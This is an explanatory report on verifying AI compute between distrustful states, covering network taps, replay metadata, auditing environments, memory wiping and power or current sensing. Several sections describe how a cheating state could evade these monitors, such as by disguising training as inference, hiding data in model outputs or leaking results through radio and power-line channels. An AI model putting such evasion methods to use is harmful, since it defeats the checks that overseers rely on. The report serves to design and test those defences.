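# Verifying AI Compute Between Parties That Do Not Trust Each Other: Replay Metadata, Auditing Environments and Sampling

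## What rival parties want to verify about each other's AI computing

AI compute verification is the practice of checking what computations a party runs on its AI chips without relying on that party's word. ("Compute" means both the chips and the processing they do.) The field borrows from nuclear arms control and computer security, and so far consists mostly of designs and early experiments. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) sets out the most detailed design yet for a system that could be installed in existing data centers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers have proposed an international halt to dangerous AI development, released it as a working paper on 23 June 2026.

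Political interest grew in the same year. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, by the count of the Washington think tank IFP, called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP wants the US to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments agreed in September to such a dialogue and to a channel for AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

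### Two states, two rules

Two states, A and B, might agree to run only models on a shared approved-model list (the sources say "whitelist") and not to train new models above a certain size. Both would rather that both kept these rules than that neither did. But A would do better still by secretly training a stronger model while B held back. B knows this and faces the same temptation. Harack, Trager and colleagues liken such deadlocks to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players fail to cooperate although both would gain from it, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the University of Oxford. If each state could check on the other, both might accept a deal that neither dares to sign today.

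The prover is the party that owns the chips and has to show that it keeps the rules, and the verifier is the party that checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security. In a treaty between states A and B, each state has both roles, as prover for its own data centers and verifier for the other's.

Cankaya assumes that the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies and looking for a way to break the rules undetected. The verifier is another such alliance, willing to use the inspections to steal the prover's models, code and training data. Both have the best hackers in the world, but neither wants to be caught cheating, which makes each what the literature calls a covert adversary. The system therefore only needs to make it very likely that the verifier will catch any evasion big enough to matter.

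Cankaya's sample rules for a US-China agreement go further than the two above. They include keeping the written reasoning of AI systems readable to human supervisors, reporting every system during and after training, approving models before any use (even inside the company that made them), and banning certain uses, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is an approved model doing forbidden work. The chips run the software they should, so only the content of the conversation reveals the violation. A system that could catch this could also catch an unapproved model or a hidden training run.

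### What the chips do, and how to seal a record of it

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that applies them. Text enters and leaves as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference means running a finished model. The chips use the weights to compute the next token from the tokens so far, append it, and repeat. Each repetition is a forward pass. To save time, the chips usually process many requests together in a batch. Training changes the weights over many steps. In each step, the model makes predictions on training data, and the program measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. A workload is one answered request or one training step.

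As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, an inspector without special tools can stand in the same room as a computer and learn essentially nothing about what it is computing.

The basic tool in all the designs is the commitment, and it is simple enough to show by example. Suppose A keeps a record of one request: the model used, the prompt, the answer. A runs the record through a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a short string. Say the string begins 9c41. A sends B the string and nothing else, and B cannot work backwards from it to the record. Three weeks later B asks A to open the commitment. A produces the record and anyone can hash it again. If the same string comes out, this is the record A held three weeks ago. Had A changed "model 12" to "model 7" in the meantime, a completely different string would come out, and finding a second record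 that happens to give the first string is beyond any computer. (If B could guess the record, B could also hash the guesses and look for a match, so with short or predictable data A should mix in a secret random number first.)

A commitment proves that the record has not changed since A committed to it, but A may have committed to a false record. Opening a plain commitment also reveals the record to B.

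### Checking needs data that neither side will show

A cannot show the record because it contains customers' conversations. Checking that model 12 gave the recorded answer also requires model 12, whose weights may be among A's most valuable secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would prove a state's compliance looks to that state like a loss of security. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, notes that developers' own reports do not replace outside verification.

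In principle, one party can prove what it computed without revealing its private data. In Lawfare's example, A runs an agreed program on its private data and shows B only the result, yet B can be certain that the right program ran on the right data. Chinese writers make the same point. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about weights or data.

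But the agreed program has to run on somebody's computer. The existing commercial solution is confidential computing, a feature of some recent AI chips. The parties hand over encrypted data, and the chip runs only the program they agreed on and signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, running confidential safety tests on a model. That may be enough for friendly parties, but A and B can trust the signature only as much as they trust the chip's maker. If A's industry made the chip, B has to worry that A's government had a hidden flaw built in that would let A forge a clean result, and if B's industry made it, A has to worry that it leaks A's data. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions anyway.

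Cankaya thinks inspecting a chip is not enough for both sides to trust it, and the evidence is rather strong. Researchers have built a malicious change into a chip by altering only the chemical doping of the silicon. This added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would hardly reveal it. Nuclear arms control specialists have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and by Cankaya's account they have succeeded only with extremely minimal chips. A review from that field found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

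Cankaya therefore proposes that each party bring its own computers instead of relying on a chip that both trust. Each party trusts only its own machines (its trusted computing base), and the machines check one another's results. The parts that both sides must inspect and accept are components such as glass fiber splitters, which contain no logic and have nowhere to hide any.

### What a usable system has to satisfy

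A design could meet all of this and still be useless because it arrives in ten years. Cankaya therefore adds practical demands, and they shape the system at least as much as the security does:

- It must fit onto AI hardware that already exists, since new chips take years to design and make.
- Installation should take weeks or months, with parts from supply chains that already run.
- It should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data center with $10 billion of chips that means a ceiling of $1 billion and a target of $100 million.
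- Software must do nearly all the checking, because even sparse sampling could mean millions of workloads a day.
- When the rules change, new software should be enough to check the new ones.

The cost figures are Cankaya's guess at what governments and companies would accept, and Cankaya adds that paying far more would be sensible if the alternative were a catastrophe. The percentages may also understate the burden. Nobody knows how to make hardware reliably tamper-proof against a state, so the arrangement depends on cameras, sensors or guards at the data center for as long as it runs.

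### One request, from the wire to the verdict

A user in state A asks a chatbot to summarize a contract. The request and the answer travel over a fiber link to and from a group of AI servers. A network tap on the link copies the traffic and hashes it in blocks, regardless of where each message begins or ends. State A and its rival both receive the hashes. State A keeps the traffic, or the means to regenerate it exactly, and records in its manifest that these blocks belong to this request.

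Weeks later, B randomly selects some blocks, including these, and sends A a challenge. A then feeds the original traffic, the manifest entry and the replay metadata (the hardware, software and batching details needed to repeat the computation) into the auditing environment, a small, isolated set of computers inside A's site. A and B each supply some of these computers, and in the recommended version a third party does too. Each party's machines reconstruct the request, check it against the hashes, rerun the model on the same prompt, and compare the new answer with the recorded one. They then check whether the workload is inference or training, whether the model is on the list, and whether the use is allowed.

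Finally, the machines compare their results. If the results match, both states receive a minimal message, which normally lists only the challenged hashes and reports no violation. B never sees the contract or the weights.

The process can also stop early, and the consequences depend on where it stops. If A cannot produce data that matches a hash, A has failed the challenge and has no excuse. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the parties have to investigate whether A lied about the workload or the metadata, or whether something broke. If the machines' results differ from each other, only the fact that they differ leaves the room.

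A might commit to a false account of the traffic, so the design hashes the traffic itself and then requires A's account to reproduce it.

### Where the design sits among the alternatives

Sealing traffic and repeating computations is one approach among several. Drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own if fully developed.

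| Layer | What the verifier relies on | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Functions inside AI chips that log their activity | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange, compared with declared uses | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and the like, plus partial re-running of declared work | Needs new sensors and separate trusted computers |
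| Whistleblower programs | Staff who report violations | Depends on how many accomplices there are, and how loyal |
| Interviews | Contradictions in what staff tell inspectors | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, hacking, intercepted signals | Adversarial; third parties can hardly check the findings |

Cankaya's design combines the second layer with the re-running that Baker and colleagues place in the second and third layers. By default, it monitors the link between a group of servers and the outside world, whereas the tap layer in the table monitors the links between chips, where traffic is enormous. The outside link carries far less data, and carries it as readable tokens.

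The four subgoals in the same report are more useful than the layers for judging any one design. The verifier has to confirm that declared workloads happened as declared (1.A), that they obey the rules (1.B), that declared data centers do no undeclared work (2.A), and that there are no undeclared data centers (2.B). A prover who wants to cheat will pick whichever of the four has the weakest check, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that this check catches it. The design uses replay for 1.A and screening for 1.B. For 2.A, it requires that the recorded inputs and declared workloads explain practically everything that leaves the servers. It has no check for 2.B, because a tap provides no information about a building that nobody has told the verifier about. Satellites, chip registries or spies would have to find those buildings.

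Harack and colleagues sort possible AI agreements into five families, from sharing knowledge to regulating development, and ask which ones states could verify. They conclude that states could not verify rules on what data centers compute today, but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites and that the rules will cover even intelligence agencies' uses of AI. Their scheme combines simple monitoring hardware in the data centers with a mutually verified data center that runs the confidential checks. Cankaya differs from them on the second part, at least in emphasis. A shared facility needs hardware that both sides accept, or some substitute for it, and the secret data has to travel there. Cankaya prefers to keep the data in the prover's building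 and resolve disputes there using rival machines.

The most recent overview is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese, American and other authors. The Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November. Shih, Song and colleagues sort the approaches into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treat them as complementary. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries would accept will take more research, more testing and talks with the authorities.

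### Would totals be enough?

Cankaya argues that simply measuring how much computing the other side does cannot replace checks on single requests. The total number of operations in a training run, or the split between training and inference, gives little information about whether a state follows rules like those in the sample list.

The same amount of computing can serve very different purposes. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. By the usual rules of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token and inference takes two. A month's operations could therefore train a model with 100 billion weights on about 17 trillion tokens, or let a finished model of that size process 50 trillion tokens for customers. The training run may break the treaty, while the customer work may be ordinary business. Inference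 on that many tokens also takes the same number of operations whether the model is translating letters or committing fraud.

Other proposals, however, focus on quantities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training. If the rule is a cap, the parties must verify the total. Baker and colleagues base their whole framework on compute accounting, which requires a compliant explanation for every large block of computing, where "large" means thousands of chips over several months. They concede that a rule such as "fewer than X operations" may miss what policymakers care about.

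Urgency also favors a crude alarm that flags possible training, because it could be in use long before anyone can record every forward pass. The alarm would only have to justify a closer look. Cloud providers already log power draw, chip utilization and temperature, and Cankaya mentions a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI inspector used such readings to tell training from inference and to estimate a model's size.

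Compute totals can help A and B verify the limit on training, provided something else distinguishes training from inference. They can't help verify the approved-model list, because an approved model and a forbidden one of the same size use the same amount of computing. Totals are useful even in Cankaya's scheme, for subgoal 2.A, because replaying a sample of declared work cannot reveal work that A never declared. A gap between what the chips could have done and what A accounts for is one of the few signs of undeclared work.

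### How much of this exists

As of December 2026, no state or company uses a system like this to check on a rival. Cankaya presents the paper as a draft, version 0.2, meant to recommend what the field should build and to provoke specialists into pointing out its flaws. It leaves many questions open for them, some as basic as where the verifier's end of the link should physically be. In a later note, Cankaya calls version 0.2 "already outdated". Zero-knowledge proofs, which could replace the auditing environment with pure cryptography, turned out to be closer to practical use than Cankaya had assumed in the draft, and less intrusive ways of capturing evidence than network taps look promising.

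Parts of the system are being built. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written shortly after the July letter, describes the engineering firm's pilot, which combines network taps with approximate recomputation on a single rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded red team attacks verification mechanisms and publishes its findings, including failures. A related design, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, also uses commitments, random challenges and recomputation between parties that distrust each other's hardware, and includes a plan for a prototype.

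Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research makes substantial progress, which leaves whistleblowers, interviews and spies as the layers available at short notice. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates what it would take to stop servers from secretly training by using inference checks. At least one of three things would have to work: accounting for more than 95% of the computation, wiping the servers' memory every few minutes, or recomputing outputs so closely that less than 0.01% of their capacity could carry hidden data. Its author knew of no prototype that had achieved any of them. These thresholds are one person's estimate and depend on today's training algorithms. Still, they show that the "weeks or months" in Cankaya's list should be read as the time needed to install a finished system, which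 nobody has yet built.

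## Recording what the chips did and looking for work left off the record

Any such system first has to route all traffic between the prover's chips and the outside world through a few known points. Cankaya therefore draws a perimeter around a group of AI servers and lets only monitored links cross it. For inference, the group can be as small as a pod of a few hundred chips. The many chips running a large model exchange enormous amounts of intermediate results, and in a pod of that size all of this traffic stays inside the perimeter. Prompts, answers, files and management commands still cross it.

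Training is a worse fit for this approach because a single run can fill a whole cluster, and its chips exchange updates at every step. The verifier would have to either extend the perimeter around the whole run or tap the links inside it, which carry so much traffic that Cankaya would record only random stretches. A run that spans two data centers also sends this traffic out of the building. The verifier could require that whatever leaves one monitored site arrives unchanged at another, but the taps would then have to handle far more data than customers generate.

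### From the wire to the manifest

The tap copies everything on the front-end link, which connects the servers to their users. The contract summary from the earlier example travels there alongside other customers' requests, administrators' login sessions and file transfers, and the tap does not sort them. It groups the small packets that carry all network data by a fixed rule, hashes the contents of each group and sends out the hash. Cankaya wants to build this into fixed circuits, with no software and no ability to interpret content. The verifier relies on the tap, and the tap handles the prover's secrets inside the prover's building, so every extra function would give one side or the other something to attack.

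The tap also sends no timestamps, so each party records for itself when a hash arrives. If the tap did send very precise timestamps, a malicious one could leak a little customer data with each hash by hiding it in the last digits, which nobody can check. The prover can check the hash itself, because the traffic determines every bit of it.

The tap sends the hashes over a fiber with a splitter, so both parties receive and store the same stream. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with the stream. If they match, the tap has sent the verifier nothing but the hashes.

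The prover could save storage by regenerating the traffic on demand instead of keeping the plaintext. This is difficult because ordinary network software splits the same data into packets differently each time. Cankaya cites unpublished research in which custom networking software produced identical packets across several machines.

Finally, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what the manifest has to contain. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. One prompt produces an answer of 120 tokens, and the next produces an answer of 70. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and tokens 1 to 30 of the second. The next hash starts at token 31 of the second answer and continues into whatever follows. If the verifier challenges the first hash, the prover looks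 it up in the manifest and finds that both prompts have to go into the auditing environment.

Cankaya suggests keeping two versions of the manifest. The private one holds details such as tokens, for use inside the auditing environment. The public one shows the verifier only what each run of hashes is, such as an answer to a prompt or a file download. Without the public version, the verifier would have to challenge long stretches of traffic to be sure of getting complete files.

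The parties also have to agree on how many packets share a hash. Hashing every packet separately would produce too many hashes to manage, but if one hash covered a month of packets, a single challenge would mean recomputing the whole month's work. Very small groups are also unsafe for the prover, because the verifier could guess their contents from the hash. A model's vocabulary has around 200,000 tokens, so if a hash covers one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier can hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip could try about 5 × 10²⁰ inputs in a month. If only about 1,000 tokens are plausible at each position, that is enough to guess sequences of just under seven tokens. They recommend at least ten tokens per message, or hashes that each cover about 100 packets.

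The links between the chips carry far more data than the front-end link. They are also sensitive to delay, so a device that intercepts and cleans their traffic would slow down the computation. Most of that traffic is tensors, large arrays of numbers that are hard to interpret until someone works out which tokens they belong to. Tapping only the front-end link avoids these problems, but the tap does not record work that stays among the chips.

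### A gateway without a commonly trusted processor

A passive tap leaves a gap because the hashes cover the contents of packets but not their headers, parts of which the sender can fill in freely. One such part is the port number, which computers use to tell their connections apart. A client that chooses between ports 5000 and 5001 sends one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The timing and order of packets can also carry messages.

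Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device that sits in the network link. An active warden (a device that removes hidden messages from traffic) replaces each free header field with a random number and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place. To generate each random number, the prover's machine and the verifier's machine each commit to a number and then reveal it, and the device combines the two bit by bit. The result is random as long as at least one of the two numbers was, so neither party can choose it to hide a message. A fixed formula would also prevent hidden messages but would make connections predictable, and attackers can hijack predictable connections. The machines prepare the numbers in bulk so that no packet has to wait for one. The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

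The device then hashes the contents. The verifier relies on the processor that does this, and the prover checks a copy of its output through a splitter. A unit that the prover controls re-times the outgoing hashes so that the processor can't signal through small delays. The verifier's equipment uses a second splitter to confirm that this unit forwarded the hashes unchanged. Both sides also check the warden's output to confirm that it used the agreed random numbers.

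This solves the problem of trusting the processors. When two machines disagree, though, one of them has to raise an alarm, and Cankaya lists as an open question what kind of alarm channel could withstand a state that wants to silence it.

### Speed and cost

The only speed figure from running the design itself comes from a Python simulation by Cankaya and colleagues, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A data center with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out about 320 gigabits a second, roughly 8,000 times as much, if every token were sent in its own 200-byte wrapper, as in some chatbot services.

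The evidence for feasibility therefore comes from components that others have built. Published hashing circuits each process about 34 gigabits a second. Twelve of them would process about 410 gigabits a second and take up roughly 13% of an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture, that costs around $4,000. Researchers at Rice University turned a programmable network switch into a warden for 100-gigabit links. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial FPGA devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp its trading traffic.

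Storage costs more. In the same scenario, the prover accumulates about 1,260 petabytes of plaintext a year, enough to fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes. At €500 each, the drives cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. The estimate assumes a very wasteful format, and storing only the tokens would shrink it by orders of magnitude. But it covers only the drives themselves, and only the answers sent to customers. Nobody has published a breakdown of what else crosses the front-end link of an AI data center. If the other traffic were ten times as large as the answers and the prover had to store it too, the drives alone would cost about €250 million a year.

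Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They had not tested the design on hardware when they published it.

### Work that leaves no record

Every challenge starts from a hash. Suppose state A serves customers on 80% of a pod's chip time and secretly trains a model on the rest. If the training run sends nothing over the front-end link, it generates no packets, and so no hashes. State B could open every hash in the record and check all the work behind them without finding the training, so neither random selection nor a higher sampling rate would help.

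Secret computing is of little use until its results get out. The gateway is meant to keep them in, but Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly prevent the work itself. A terabyte of weights is hard to smuggle out, but something as small as a page of computer code or the answer to one strategic question might get through. State A could also leave the finished model on its servers until it quits the treaty. The verifier therefore needs ways to look for the hidden work directly.

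### Memory challenges and memory wiping

A hidden training run has to keep its weights somewhere. In a memory challenge, the verifier asks a server for a randomly chosen piece of the data that the prover claims to hold in its memory, and times the answer. If the server has filled that memory with something else, it has to fetch the piece from elsewhere, and this takes longer. Cankaya gives these figures:

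| Where the data is | Typical time to read it |
|---|---|
| The server's own main memory | 70–200 nanoseconds |
| Another server's memory, over a fast network | 1,000–2,000 nanoseconds |
| A very fast solid-state drive | 3,000–6,000 nanoseconds |

With well-tuned software, the timing noise between a server and a probe at its network link is in the tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds, so the delay from the detour to another server should be about ten times the noise. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet demonstrated this between two servers in a data center. Most earlier prototypes placed the probe next to the memory it tested. Installing one probe per server would also be expensive.

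With memory wiping, the verifier goes further and fills all of the memory with random noise, which the prover can't compress, then asks the prover for random samples of it. If the answers are correct and fast, the memory has no room for anything else. Afterwards the prover reloads its approved model and carries on, but any hidden run has lost its progress. Cankaya estimates that wiping a pod's working memory takes tens of minutes, and its solid-state drives hours.

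If wiping were the only defense, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* would require a wipe every few minutes, which is impossible when each wipe takes tens of minutes. Rarer wipes could still be very useful if other defenses keep the results of hidden work from escaping in between. Half an hour of wiping a week takes up 0.3% of a pod's time. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a hundred chips that train in secret for the whole week perform about 2.4 × 10²² operations before a wipe erases their work. That is about 1/400 of the 10²⁵ operations that 10,000 chips perform in a month. This limit doesn't hold if the prover can save a copy on a drive that nobody wipes, and wiping the drives too makes the stoppage several times longer.

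In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested related probes that occupy the GPU, the most common kind of AI chip. In one, the challenger sends a partly random puzzle, such as a large matrix multiplication, and the chip has to return the right answer within a time limit. If the answer is late, the chip may be busy with other work, or another machine may be doing the calculation. Another probe measures whether data sits in the chip's own memory. The researchers found that competing workloads measurably shift these timings, but they offer the results as indicators, not as proof against a determined cheater. The puzzles also use power and take up chip time that the prover would rather sell.

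### Accounting for chip time

Replay lets a verifier see what the prover's declared work consisted of and estimate how long it should have kept the chips busy. Cankaya proposes simulating how much computing power and memory that work would have used and comparing the result with what the chips could have done. For example, a pod of 500 chips, each able to produce 2,000 tokens a second, would produce 86.4 billion tokens a day at full load. If the manifest accounts for 69 billion, the remaining capacity equals about 100 chips working around the clock.

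State A may have an innocent explanation, since demand falls at night and servers break. Accounting therefore gives an upper limit on the hidden work but doesn't show that there was any. To lower that limit, the verifier needs evidence of what the chips were doing in the unexplained time.

The verifier can look for undeclared work by putting its own meter on the electricity supply, because every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) works out how much hidden computing a meter reading can rule out. But the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the prover controls. A prover can do its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy saved for something else. The meter reading will still look like honest but inefficient computing.

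Two limits apply to the hidden work, and the smaller one counts. Both are fractions of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format:

- Energy limit: h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + s
- Time limit: g × (1 − h)

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that a declared operation could plausibly use, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. s covers uncertainty about cooling, idling and other overhead, and g is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one. If declared work fills half the machine's capacity and the hidden work uses a format that runs twice as fast, the time limit is 2 × 0.5 = 1, meaning the unused half of the day can hold a full day's worth of computing at the declared format's speed.

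Measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips gave a worst-case limit of 1.16, which rules out practically nothing. A real cheater may not be able to reach that limit, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that used the same energy as honest work and hid at least 0.41. When they added every restriction they considered, including replay of the declared work under observed operating conditions, the limit fell to 0.059. So a power meter is useful mainly in combination with replay. Even then, a data center with 100,000 chips could hide up to 5.9% of its computing, or 5,900 chips' worth, which is enough for a serious training run.

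### Hidden channels out of the building

The gateway does not cover results that leave by another route. Servers give off radio waves and sound, and they can send signals through the power lines by varying how much power they draw. Cankaya asks for guards or sensors to record who enters the data center and which devices they touch, and for sensors to detect suspicious radio and acoustic signals. The verifier installs these sensors, which send it only an alarm.

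Cankaya aims to push the hidden capacity below a few kilobits a second, which is much easier than eliminating it, either by weakening the signals with enclosures and filters or by masking them with artificial noise. Radio and power lines take priority because they can carry the most data. The existing equipment was built to protect state secrets, and manufacturers assemble and test the filters largely by hand, so somebody would have to design a cheaper version for mass production.

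At a kilobit a second, a cheater would need about 250 years to get a terabyte of weights out, but could send nearly 11 megabytes a day, enough for well over a million words of plain text. A limit at this level stops the theft of a secretly trained model but does little against secret use of a model if the user only wants the answers. Cankaya leaves open how much damage such low-capacity channels allow.

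The tapped link is a bigger worry for now. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a prover running 200,000 chips at full load could hide about 40 megabits of data a second in its models' outputs if replay tolerates small deviations. At that rate, a terabyte would escape in under three days. The other remaining channels they describe are far smaller. For instance, the prover could fake hardware failures and choose the exact token at which each answer breaks off, but at normal failure rates this carries only about 1,000 bits a day. Expensive shielding around the building makes little sense until better replay has removed most of the capacity for hiding data in the outputs.

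### Current sensing

A power meter measures the amount of computing poorly, but the pattern of the current can show whether a chip was doing training or inference. Each training step ends with an update to the model's weights. Memory speed limits the chip during this update, so its power draw dips briefly. Inference doesn't update the weights, so it lacks this dip.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski probe (a coil that senses current through its magnetic field) around the supply cable of a single NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

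The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of cases for three of the disguises. For the fourth, which scatters small weight updates through ordinary inference, it caught between 48% and 88%, and adding a rule aimed at the power dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, which would slow even a cheater who escaped detection.

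This kind of detector needs examples of cheating, and a state will not supply examples of its best methods. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoids this problem by fitting a monitor only to the current drawn during permitted work (idling and inference). The monitor raises an alarm when the current looks different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current, including training hidden by five evasion strategies. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained prohibited training. When hidden training alternated with declared inference, it detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

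One alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for one chip, but at the same rate a data center with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 alarms a day. One event is too few to estimate the rate well, so the true figure could be several times higher or much lower. The verifier would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and look for ones that persist across many chips, since a serious training run occupies hundreds of chips for days. That works only if false alarms are scattered, and a software update that reaches every chip on the same morning could trigger them all at once.

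The monitor's accuracy also depends on its reference recording. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, which everyone would notice. The dangerous failure occurs when the operator secretly trains a model during the reference recording. The monitor then accepts training as normal and can miss it later. It also raises no alarm on permitted work, so it appears to be working properly. One safeguard is to run an agreed training job afterwards. If the monitor raises no alarm, its reference recording is bad.

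The experiment also tested five strategies chosen in advance, and a state that could rehearse in private against a copy of the monitor would be a harder test. All the prohibited work in the experiment was training. There is little reason to expect the monitor to detect hidden inference as well, because a forbidden model answering questions draws current in much the same way as a permitted one.

Other researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover models' designs and weights, and even users' text, so the prover, state A, would be unlikely to let state B take home detailed recordings of its chips' current. The recordings could stay in the auditing environment, or the sensors could be coarser. Gargiulo and Kulp found that cutting their sampling rate by a factor of 256 barely affected detection, though they did not test whether it protects the prover's secrets.

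### Undisclosed data centers

Critics of Cankaya's design object that state A could obey every rule at its declared sites and break them all at a secret one. They are right, and Cankaya and colleagues also treat undeclared sites as outside their gateway's scope. Once a secret site is the easier way to break the rules, making the taps more secure no longer helps.

The taps still make that route more expensive. State A has to obtain a second stock of chips and house them somewhere, instead of using the chips it already has in buildings with power and cooling. It can't easily train a model at a monitored site and move it to the secret one, because the file would cross a tapped link and leave hashes that the prover has to explain.

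Finding an undeclared data center requires other methods. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 mechanisms, notes that large clusters can be detected from their electricity consumption and that infrared cameras can pick up their heat. Neither signal distinguishes AI from other computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training by power use. A suspicious building would be grounds for an inspection if the treaty allows one. Records of who bought which chips would help narrow the search, and they work best while few factories can make advanced chips. Ansari expects that period to end, perhaps before the more ambitious hardware mechanisms are ready.

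### Should coarse telemetry come first?

There is a strong case for starting with the crude training alarm described earlier and adding records of every request later. Ansari rates billing records, workload classification and coarse power monitoring as deployable today. Classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using data from cooperative users. Trustworthy operation counters inside the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

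But those results come from operators who had no reason to cheat. The operator controls the software that reads a chip's built-in sensors, and could invent the numbers or replay readings recorded during permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that no improvement to the classifier can fix this. Even with genuine readings, a detector that Rahman and Tajdari built on such telemetry caught only 42.6% of cases using the hardest disguise, although its average accuracy over twenty strategies was 98.2%. Sensors that the verifier owns are harder to fool, but somebody has to install and guard them at every site, which removes much of the speed advantage.

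Coarse telemetry is worth deploying as a tripwire between parties that mostly cooperate, even before the full system is ready. But if an alarm goes off in March and inspectors arrive in April, the chips will be running other work, and the inspectors will have nothing to examine unless someone kept a record. Taps are therefore worth installing at about the same time, even before replay works well. The hashes they record make later changes to the evidence detectable, so the parties can examine it years later with better software, for as long as the prover has to keep the plaintext.

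## The metadata needed to repeat a model's computation exactly

The auditing environment checks whether the declared model produced the recorded traffic by running the model again, but the results often differ slightly even when everyone is honest. If the verifier tolerated small differences, a cheater could hide data in them, up to 40 megabits per second by the earlier estimate. Exact replay prevents this by requiring the second run to match the first bit for bit. This already works for inference on common hardware, as long as the prover records how it ran the computation.

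### Why the same sum can have two answers

AI chips store numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of leading digits, much like scientific notation. The 32-bit version keeps 24 binary digits. Near 100,000,000 it can therefore represent only every eighth whole number, and the chip rounds everything else. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, so the order of a sum matters:

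- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A forward pass consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and each entry in the result is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products. A GPU program called a kernel splits this sum into pieces, computes them in parallel and adds up the partial sums. NVIDIA's libraries contain many kernels for the same multiplication, and they split the sum in different ways. The results usually differ only in the last digit or two, but these differences pass through dozens of layers and can change the text. Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.61370 as the next word and "green" the rest. The software draws a random number, 0.61369, and picks "blue" because the number is below 0.61370. If another order of addition had lowered the probability to 0.61368, the same draw would have picked "green", and the rest of the answer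 would have followed from that word instead.

### Race conditions, batch size and random choice

Identical prompts can produce different outputs because of race conditions, changing batch sizes or deliberate randomness. Only race conditions rule out exact replay.

In a race condition, many groups of threads on the chip use an instruction called an atomic add to add their partial sums to the same memory cell, each as soon as it finishes. The order in which they finish depends on things like memory delays and the chip's temperature, so it changes from run to run, and nobody records it. Modern kernels rarely use atomic adds on floating-point numbers. In the test set of *RESOLVE* (2026), a tool for checking GPU kernels, only one kernel in 100 did.

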